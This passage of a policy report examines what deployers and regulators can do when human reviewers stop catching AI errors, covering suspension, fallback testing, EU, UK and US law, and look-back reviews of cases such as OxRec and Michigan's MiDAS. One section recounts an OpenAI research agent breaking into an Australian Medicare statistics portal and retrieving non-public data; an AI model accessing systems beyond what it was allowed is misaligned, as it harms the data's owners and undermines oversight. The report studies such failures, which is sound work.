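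The right choice depends on why reviewers are missing errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that deployers train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them and keep up their skills. This should help a team whose performance drops in the afternoon. Such measures would have done little for Polish job counsellors, who knew the system was poor but had reasons not to override it.

In theory, mandatory second review can immediately restore the office's normal catch rate. If two reviewers each catch 55% of errors, miss them independently and can each override the AI, together they catch 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. But the second review cuts the team's capacity from 700 cases a day to 350 and nearly doubles false overrides. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, the catch rate stays at 55%.

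Restricting the AI to an advisory role helps only if its decisions previously took effect unless someone intervened, because refusals then no longer take effect unchecked while the office is closed. If every decision already waited for a reviewer, calling the AI's output "advice" changes nothing.

The deployer can remove particular powers from an AI agent. An agent that gathers evidence for benefit claims could keep searching and drafting but lose the ability to send letters or make payments. This limits the damage from a careless approval and reduces the number of approval prompts, so the user is more likely to read the rest.

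If the harm is irreversible, it makes sense to start with a strong restriction and relax it as evidence comes in. If the harm is easy to reverse, the office can start with a mild restriction, as long as it sets a date for tightening the restriction if the scores don't improve.

### When stopping causes harm

Suppose all of the AI's errors in the benefit office are wrongful refusals. With 35 errors a day and a catch rate of 55%, the office wrongly refuses about 16 people a day. Stopping all decisions for a five-day week would prevent about 79 wrongful refusals but make 3,500 people wait. Stopping does more harm than good if the average delay is more than about 2% as bad as a wrongful refusal, which it probably is for people waiting for an advance.

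After the restart, the backlog of 3,500 extra cases will also put reviewers under pressure to hurry, which may be why they were missing errors in the first place.

The office also has to decide what happens to each case while the system is off. If DWP switched off its fraud model, for example, it could pay every request, or have staff check either all of them or a random sample. Paying everyone would lose some money to fraud, about £570 per advance on average, while checking everyone would make honest claimants wait. The department can absorb a loss of a few hundred pounds more easily than the cleaner can go a month without rent money, so paying everyone would often be better during a short suspension.

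Urgent care needs a different compromise. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to rank emergency patients and finds that nurses have stopped questioning its rankings. Switching it off without a replacement could leave very sick patients waiting. The hospital could instead let the AI move patients up the queue but not down, while a nurse ranks everyone else. Patients it wrongly moved up would still delay others, but nobody would wait longer because the AI had rated them less urgent.

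A Dutch case shows how a narrow restriction can preserve a system's benefits. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help early. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of whom the agency found through the algorithm. In May 2025 the national audit office criticised serious flaws, including that fraud investigators could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026.

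Switching the system off would remove that danger, but some parents would get into debt that the agency could have helped them avoid. Instead of abolishing the system or keeping it as it is, the agency could close the notes to investigators, which would deal with the same danger and let the help continue. This would not fix the algorithm's other flaws, and people still couldn't check how it works, because the agency has failed to list it in the public register.

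### Testing the fallback before it is needed

A good fallback process affects how far to restrict the AI, because the office can stop using it without stopping decisions. Suppose staff at the benefit office need ten minutes to decide a request without the AI. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day could handle 420 of the 700 requests. They would need seven more colleagues to keep up, or a rule for taking the most urgent cases first.

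The office also needs to know how often staff are wrong when they decide alone. In this example, the AI and its failing reviewers together wrongly refuse about 16 people a day, or 2.3% of requests. If staff working alone get 4% wrong, they make 28 errors a day, and switching to them does more harm than leaving the AI on. A breakdown of oversight is always a reason to act, but if the AI is accurate enough, the best response may be to repair the review while the AI keeps running.

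The office could learn these figures by sending a small random share of cases through the fallback every week. This would show how long each decision takes and which old forms or passwords no longer work, and an expert could recheck a sample for errors. These cases would also keep reviewers in practice, which matters if working with the AI erodes their skill.

A written plan is much weaker evidence. *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTech Review, 2024) reports that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audited two Australian agencies and found that neither was well placed to keep services going or recover them after a major breach. One was Services Australia, which pays benefits and runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ANAO also noted that 82% of the government bodies surveyed said they had an incident response plan. These findings are about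 cyberattacks, but a benefit office whose fallback exists only on paper has the same problem.

### The suspension of OxRec in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted offenders, faced this choice in 2026. Since 2018 it had used an algorithm called OxRec to predict whether they would reoffend. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* that OxRec had never predicted the risk accurately because it contained swapped formulas, and that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. OxRec also used variables that could lead to discrimination.

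In its answers to questions from the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government put the share of people misjudged at about 21% for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending. Some were judged more dangerous than they were, and others less dangerous.

The trigger came from outside the probation service. A probation officer or judge looking at one file could hardly have noticed the swapped formulas, so somebody had to check the calculations. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid began supervising algorithms in the justice system only in 2025, according to its full report, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*.

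The inspectorate told the probation service to fix the faults quickly or suspend OxRec temporarily, which left the choice to the organisation that used it. OxRec went out of use on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its findings. But the service and the ministry had known the provisional findings since mid-2025, and the inspectorate had finished its report in December. The government told parliament that pausing OxRec responsibly any earlier "was not considered possible".

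That may be true, since the courts could not go without advice. But prosecutors and judges could have gone on receiving misjudged risks for more than half a year after the first warning. If the service had regularly practised working without OxRec, it might have been able to stop using it within days. It could also have warned the courts about the scores while it prepared the pause.

Probation officers presumably relied on their own assessments in place of OxRec's scores. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants to bring OxRec back once all the improvements are in place, because it says the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. This suggests that the ministry expects officers working without it to be slower and to differ more from each other. It doesn't show whether their advice is also less accurate, which should decide how urgently the service needs OxRec back.

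*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses OxRec, a classical statistical model, to explore whether such tools count as AI under European law. The answer may affect which legal duties apply, but the practical problem of stopping a faulty score that courts rely on is the same either way.

### Telling people before all the facts are in

On the day it restricts a system, a deployer should tell its reviewers, the provider, the staff who answer claimants' calls and anyone else who relies on the decisions. People who may have been harmed need to know early enough to protect themselves, for instance by asking a landlord for more time. The law may set deadlines for telling regulators.

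Australia's experience with OpenAI in 2026 shows what happens when the first message comes late. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, not a benefit system with a reviewer, but the problem of notification was much the same. Information Age's timeline, based on documents released to parliament, shows where the time went:

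| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the government's cyber and AI safety bodies have learned of the incident. | 92 |

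The breach went undetected for the first 54 days, a period that better monitoring might have shortened. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

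The agency could have kept an early warning confidential while it closed the hole in the portal. This would have reduced the risk of needless alarm, which is a reason to wait for the facts. An email in August might have frightened people for nothing, since OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. When the agency's staff did read the email, they checked the vulnerability and strengthened the system at the same time.

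The choice of channel also caused delay. An email to a public inbox went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news then took another week to reach the centre of government. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticised the government. Officials had designed and tested their procedures for malicious attacks, and the procedures did not help them recognise an unfamiliar kind of incident. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

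Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A deployer can avoid much of this delay by agreeing on contact names and phone numbers with its provider and partners in advance. The first message only has to state what has happened, which decisions it may affect, what the sender still doesn't know and when the next update will come. The benefit office could send such a message on the Tuesday afternoon, before it knows whether it has harmed 30 people or 240.

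### Conditions for a restart

When restricting the system, the decision-maker should write down the conditions for restarting it. A month later the queue will be long, and people will be inclined to accept weaker evidence.

One more test with 20 planted errors would not be enough to show that reviewers have recovered. A team that still catches only 50% of errors has a one-in-four chance of catching 12 or more, which is high enough to avoid escalation. If the office instead plants 100 errors and requires 75 catches, a team with a true catch rate of 80% will pass about 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% will pass only about 2% of the time.

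The reviewers can take this test while the system is off. The AI still makes recommendations and the reviewers respond as usual, but the decisions that take effect come from the fallback process. This takes extra staff time, but it shows whether the AI and its reviewers together do better than people working without the AI. If they don't, the office has little reason to restart the system.

Someone must also have found the cause and dealt with it. Good scores from a rested team are weak evidence if the team will return to the same workload. For OxRec, correcting the formulas would fix the predictions, but the service also needs a way to detect the next fault, such as regularly comparing the scores with an independent calculation.

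The office can then restore the system in stages, for example with 10% of cases in the first week and 50% in the second, while testing more often than before. The independent person approves each stage and reinstates the previous restriction if the team's score falls below the limit.

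## What the law requires when oversight fails

A deployer whose reviewers miss most errors may have to tell a regulator, and in some cases must switch the system off. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the AI Act, which will cover new hiring and credit tools from December 2027. Data protection law already applies to such tools in the EU and Britain. The United States has narrower rules for federal agencies and health insurers. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

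### One hiring tool under the AI Act

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews and misjudges people when the audio is poor. Suppose a provider launches it in 2028 and sells it to a supermarket chain. The tool recommends whom to reject, and a recruiter confirms or overrides each recommendation. It wrongly recommends rejecting 500 applicants a year. Recruiters used to catch 70% of these errors, which left 150 people wrongly rejected. A seeded-error test now shows that they catch only 5%, which leaves 475 wrongly rejected even though the tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

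The European Commission's *AI Act* classifies CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk uses, and an interview scorer belongs in the same group. Article 14 therefore requires the provider to design the scorer so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also describe the necessary oversight measures in the instructions for use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the supermarket to follow the tool's instructions, monitor it and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The word "support" is the closest the article comes to requiring enough time per case. A recruiter with 21 seconds for each interview arguably lacks that support.

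The supermarket must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That is short, given that appeals and court cases can take years. These logs record what the tool did, so they may not show whether the recruiter played the interview before rejecting the applicant.

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting data, partly from its customers, on how the tool performs, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. If the provider has reason to think the tool falls short, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately and to tell its customers.

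It may be hard to decide whether the provider or the supermarket is responsible for a failure. The provider should fix the design if the screen hides that the audio was poor, and the supermarket should fix the workload if recruiters have no time to listen. Comparing results across customers would help, because a problem at every company using the tool probably comes from the design, while a problem at only one probably comes from the workplace. Usually only the provider can make that comparison, and only if customers share their override and test results.

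A bank with a failing credit tool would face slightly different rules. It meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. It also has to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, a duty most private employers don't have. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to send the results to the authority.

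### Reporting a breakdown when nobody has proved harm

The supermarket knows that its recruiters miss most errors, but it has not yet identified anyone they wrongly rejected. Its duty to report depends on whether the breakdown counts as a *serious incident* or a *risk*.

An incident is serious only if it led, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", as worded in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Likelihood is enough for the link between the AI and the harm, but the harm itself must have happened, so a bad test score alone is not a serious incident.

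A severe breakdown of oversight can be reportable before anyone has proved harm. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, if a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may result in a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which requires only a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The article names only suspension as a response, although a narrower restriction will sometimes do less damage.

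Read literally, the duty to notify and suspend covers only dangers that arise when a system is used "according to the instructions". If the instructions call for six minutes per interview and the supermarket allows 21 seconds, the danger comes from ignoring them, so the duty wouldn't apply. The supermarket would have broken other parts of Article 26, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone. A court might well reject this reading because it favours the more careless deployer.

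The risk also has to concern health, safety or fundamental rights. A supermarket job is not a fundamental right, so 475 wrongful rejections spread evenly across all applicants might not qualify. If the rejections fall mostly on non-native speakers, they threaten the right to non-discrimination, and the case for reporting is much stronger.

### When a reviewer stands between the AI and the harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an AI's error as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. This largely rules out any defence by the provider that the recruiter, not the tool, rejected the applicants. The guidance's examples include a doctor who follows a wrong reading of a scan, a lender who refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer who considers only the candidates left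 after a biased CV check.

The draft also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. The tool's errors can therefore become reportable when the review has failed, even if the tool itself has not got worse.

But the draft excludes harm that results from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider would have a weak case for calling automation bias unexpected, since Article 14 lists it as something designers should prepare for. The provider would have a better case if recruiters had approved rejections in batches of 50 without opening them.

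The draft limits reporting of fundamental rights infringements to those that interfere significantly with the rights "on a large scale", but does not give a number. A single wrongly refused loan can meet the causation test and still not be reportable. A deployer that handles each complaint separately may therefore cross the threshold without noticing.

The consultation on the draft closed in November 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in late July 2026 that the Commission had not published a final version, and none appears to have followed since.

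These are the main deadlines once the duties apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the two 24-hour limits, which come from the draft, not the Act.

| Who acts | What starts the clock | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Reason to suspect a risk | Suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay |
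| Deployer | Identifying a serious incident | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours |
| Provider | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Report to the authority | 15 days at most, or 10 if someone has died |
| Provider | Becoming aware of a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report to the authority | 2 days at most |
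| Provider | A question from the authority | Reply | 24 hours under the draft |
| Authority | Receiving the report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |

A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties. The two-day limit could apply to the supermarket's tool if the same unlawful discrimination was harming applicants in at least three EU countries at once. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete first report.

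The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An update that fixed the audio fault might affect that evaluation unless the provider had first saved the old version and its logs.

### What the authorities can do

Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 82 also lets the authority demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

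The amendment in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved some of this work to the Commission's AI Office. The Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it receives their incident reports. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

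The AI Office's exclusive powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or part of the provider's group. If the interview scorer ran on its provider's own language model, the AI Office would examine the tool and a national authority would examine the supermarket. Each would have only part of the evidence about why recruiters were missing errors, so they would need to cooperate, as the regulation requires.

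Article 99 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a deployer's breach of Article 26, but it doesn't list a provider's failure to report an incident under Article 73. National law sets the penalty for that failure, except where the AI Office is in charge. The AI Office can fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision.

### When the duties start

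The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, which gives different dates for different parts of the Act:

| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Oversight design, corrective action and deployer duties (Articles 14, 20 and 26) for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 December 2027 |
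| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring, incident reports and authorities' powers (Articles 72, 73 and 79) | 2 August 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Providers' duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents have formally applied since August 2026, but they probably do little yet for someone a hiring tool rejects today. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, including every hiring tool now in use, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027, which suggests that lawmakers didn't expect much monitoring before then.

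The exemption could last for years. It covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design. If the quality of human review collapsed, the tool would still be exempt because its design would not have changed. Benefit agencies and other public bodies have a deadline in 2030, but a private employer with an old tool has none.

### The draft standard for human oversight

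Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard for human oversight will be EN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the contents of the draft, prEN 18229-3.

The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Its clauses cover overload, conflict, how quickly people need to react, and what to do when they can't intervene in real time. They also cover ways to disregard, override or reverse an output, and *safe state transition*, which means moving the system into a condition where it can't do further harm. For the interview scorer, that could mean holding all rejections until someone reviews them.

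Its most promising clause is "Testing for automation bias", which is separate from the clause on awareness. A test could show that recruiters miss errors even after they have all read a warning about the bias. But both clauses start on the same page as the next topic, which leaves little room for sample sizes, types of error or a passing score. The section on remote biometric identification, by contrast, runs to about two pages.

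Nobody can rely on the draft yet. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard has come out and the others are still in development. Companies that commented on the draft and the people who would have to rely on it still have time to influence how demanding the bias test will be.

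### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act handles automation bias badly. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Article 14 requires providers only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a warning to the manual should not count as compliance if it changes nothing, because the same article requires oversight to be effective.

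Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act, which mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, puts this duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the two that should have it. Providers control the screen and the instructions, while deployers control the workload, the training and whether staff answer for their decisions. They argue that deployers' duty to provide competent and supported overseers should extend to the causes of automation bias that deployers control. This reading is sensible, but a deployer could reply that the text of that duty doesn't mention automation bias.

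Singling out one bias could also lead providers to encourage too much suspicion of their tools. A tool that constantly warns recruiters about its mistakes might lead them to override correct recommendations, which would harm both applicants and employers. The draft standard would avoid this if its test measured how often people override correct recommendations as well as how often they miss errors.

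Enforcement is harder still, because one bad decision can't prove automation bias and repeating a company's review process as an experiment is expensive. Investigators also need to know what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But a difference of one person could easily be chance, and an employer could reasonably decide that the process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a court would have to rely mainly on experts, who could look for signs such as suspicious time stamps.

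This argument is convincing for fairness but too pessimistic about plain factual errors, which an authority could measure by ordering a seeded-error test. The authority also wouldn't need to prove that a psychological bias was the cause. If recruiters catch 5% of errors because they are afraid of their manager, oversight has failed even though they may not be biased.

Laux and Ruschemeier find another gap in Article 6, which lets providers decide for themselves that some tools in sensitive fields are not high-risk. One ground is that the tool isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias makes this ground unreliable, because a tool can influence people even if its provider didn't intend it to. The gap is smaller for hiring and credit, since the Act always treats listed tools as high-risk when they profile people, as an interview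 scorer does.

### When a human decision counts as automated

Applicants in the EU already have some protection, with more due in 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

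In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can apply even when the person responsible at the bank has the power to decide otherwise. They add that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties would not guarantee that a decision falls outside Article 22.

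A breakdown in oversight can therefore change a decision's legal status even if the software stays the same. The supermarket is making human decisions as long as its recruiters genuinely weigh the interview score against other evidence, but once they follow the score almost automatically, it may be making automated ones, in which case it needs an exception and extra safeguards. The safeguards generally include the right to obtain human intervention, state one's case and contest the decision.

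In such a case, answers that recruiters had recorded before seeing the score would be more useful evidence than the agreement rate, which would be as ambiguous in court as it was for VioGén.

Article 22 is also a poor measure of whether review works, because it protects people from decisions made without meaningful human involvement but doesn't guarantee that the human will decide well. A recruiter who listens to every interview and thinks hard about it is meaningfully involved, even if they miss most of the tool's errors.

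### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

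This wording makes the quality of human involvement part of the statute, but failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

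If the DWP employee rubber-stamped the refusal of the cleaner's advance, the department could owe her those safeguards. It would probably not offer them, because its records show that a human decided. To claim them, she would have to suspect that nobody had really considered her request, and she doesn't know that a model flagged it. The department can check for rubber-stamping much more easily than she can, by testing its own staff.

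The ICO's guidance on human review describes written test plans and mystery shopping, which an organisation could use to show that its review is meaningful. These give the regulator something concrete to ask for after a complaint. But the guidance isn't legislation, so an organisation that chose a different method could still argue that its review was meaningful.

### American rules for agencies and insurers

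The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the main rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

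"Principal basis" is a better legal trigger than "solely automated" because an agency can't avoid the rules by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. Enforcement is weaker, since the official who grants waivers works for the agency that wants to use the system.

Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a doctor or another suitably qualified professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care. In the dispute over nH Predict, UnitedHealth says doctors make every refusal without relying on the tool, which would satisfy this rule if that is accurate.

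California went further with SB 1120, a law in effect since January 2025. It allows only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not an AI tool, to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators can inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review their performance. But the law sets no minimum time for a doctor's review, so a doctor who approved refusals as fast as Cigna's reportedly did could still formally make the decision. A regulator would have to prove from the timings that the doctor had not considered the patient's circumstances.

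### The evidence each regime could demand

| Rules | Evidence an investigator could demand | What may go unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, automatic logs, monitoring plans and staff training records | Reviewers who miss most errors in an older system that nobody has redesigned |
| GDPR | Proof that staff had the power and information to depart from a score, and how often they did | Careful review that still catches few errors |
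| British data protection law | The same records, plus test plans and results if the organisation has them | Safeguards for people who don't know that their decision was effectively automated |
| US federal memorandum | Impact assessments, test results and waivers | Breaches that the agency doesn't report on itself |
| US health insurance rules | Patient files, reviewers' qualifications and the criteria they used | Reviews that are too quick to be real, if nobody checks the timings |

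Seeded-error results would be the most useful evidence in every row, but none of these rules clearly requires a deployer to produce them. Testing can even put a deployer at a legal disadvantage compared with one that never tests and can truthfully say it had no reason to consider that the tool presents a risk. A supermarket that learns its recruiters catch 5% of errors does have such a reason, and may have to suspend the tool and notify the authority.

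Providers could remove much of this advantage through the instructions for use. If the instructions specified six minutes per interview and a seeded-error test every quarter, Article 26 would oblige every deployer to follow them. A provider that sells its tool as a way to save recruiters' time has little reason to include such terms, so the standard would have to require them. That requirement would fit naturally in the draft's clause on oversight measures that deployers carry out.

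## Correcting past decisions and repairing or replacing human review

When reviewers have been missing errors, the people an office has already refused need a *look-back review*, a re-examination of the decisions it made while oversight was failing. Telling a regulator about the failure doesn't correct those decisions, and repairing the review helps only the people who apply next.

### Running a look-back review

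The office first has to decide how far back to look. Starting from the last date with reliable evidence that oversight worked is safer than starting from the day somebody noticed the problem, because the problem may have been months old by then.

Suppose the benefit office's reviewers caught 11 of 20 planted errors this week, 13 three weeks ago and 16 three weeks before that. The look-back should cover six weeks, or 21,000 decisions at 700 a day, because the 16 is the most recent score that is evidence of good review. A team that catches 80% of errors is about 47 times as likely to score exactly 16 as a team that catches half. The 13 was high enough to avoid escalation, but it is not evidence of good review, because the team that catches half is slightly more likely to get that score.

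Logs can justify rechecking decisions from an even earlier date, for instance if review times halved when two colleagues left. An office that never tested its reviewers should recheck decisions going back to the day it introduced the system.

Before anyone re-decides a case, the office should stop the old decisions from doing more harm. Suspending the AI leaves those decisions in force, so debt collectors may still be taking money, and another department may still be acting on a fraud marker.

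Most of the 21,000 decisions probably don't need a second look. Suppose all of the AI's errors are wrongful refusals, and the office refused 3,000 requests in those six weeks. Ten people, each taking ten minutes per request, could re-decide all 3,000 in about seven working days. If the AI makes 35 errors a day, as in the earlier example, these reviewers would find about 470 wrongful refusals if the catch rate fell just after the good test, and about 340 if it fell three weeks later. Good reviewers would have missed some of these errors too, but the claimants should still get their money.

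When there are too many decisions to redo, the office can check a random sample of each type of case. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate for that type is probably below 1.5%, and staff can move on to types with more errors.

The people reviewing a case again should not see the AI's recommendation or the original decision, since either could anchor them. They also need any information the first reviewer lacked, such as records in the tenancy database. If the office has lost a document, they should resolve the resulting doubt in the claimant's favour.

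When the new decision favours the claimant, the office should pay first and explain afterwards, without requiring an appeal or a form. It should also tell people how to claim for further losses, such as a landlord's late fee. Robodebt's latest compensation went only to people who registered, a requirement that is hardest on those who have moved, fallen ill or stopped opening government letters.

### What Michigan found in its old fraud cases

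From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefit and to assess penalties. The computer decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The state later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

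| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The investigators appear to have halved the error rate, but the figures can't prove that. Nothing suggests that the agency assigned cases to them at random, so they may have received cases in which fraud was more likely. Either way, a review is a poor safeguard if 44% of its fraud findings are later reversed.

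Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages. The agency had spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks for which they reported no pay. This is the same mistake as Robodebt's, over a shorter period. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 5% it found that it had never overpaid the person.

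An investigator who followed the averaging practice correctly would still have reached a wrong finding, and a second investigator following it would have agreed, even without seeing the first answer. Re-deciding cases blind therefore works only if somebody has first checked the rule. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the averaging, and Michigan then reversed those findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages. Employers often didn't, so the missing evidence counted against the agency instead of the claimant.

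In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid people who did not intend to commit fraud and had wrongly accused them of it, so a reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The often-quoted error rate of 93%, reported by Associated Press (2017) among others, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases. The final rate for computer-only findings was 85%.

Michigan was right to re-examine cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and waiting for more appeals would have left some 44,000 wrong findings in place. The state also finished the review within two years of switching off the automatic decisions.

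Compensation took far longer and reached far fewer people. The look-back led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, but these only returned what the state had taken, and people who wanted damages had to rely on a class action. A 2019 state Supreme Court ruling reduced the number who could claim, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had intercepted, without giving them a chance to defend themselves.

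The court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, with payments due that quarter (Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). By then the case had lasted eight years. The state had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Lawyers had received 9,989 submissions, and just over 3,000 people were to be paid, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

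### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Redress in the Netherlands has been much more generous, and it continues. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back large amounts of childcare benefit, often over small mistakes. A risk-scoring model picked some of the applications that officials checked, but harsh rules and the officials' own decisions caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

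The latest totals come from an October 2026 interview with the responsible minister, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The more detailed figures come from the government's March 2026 answers to parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*.

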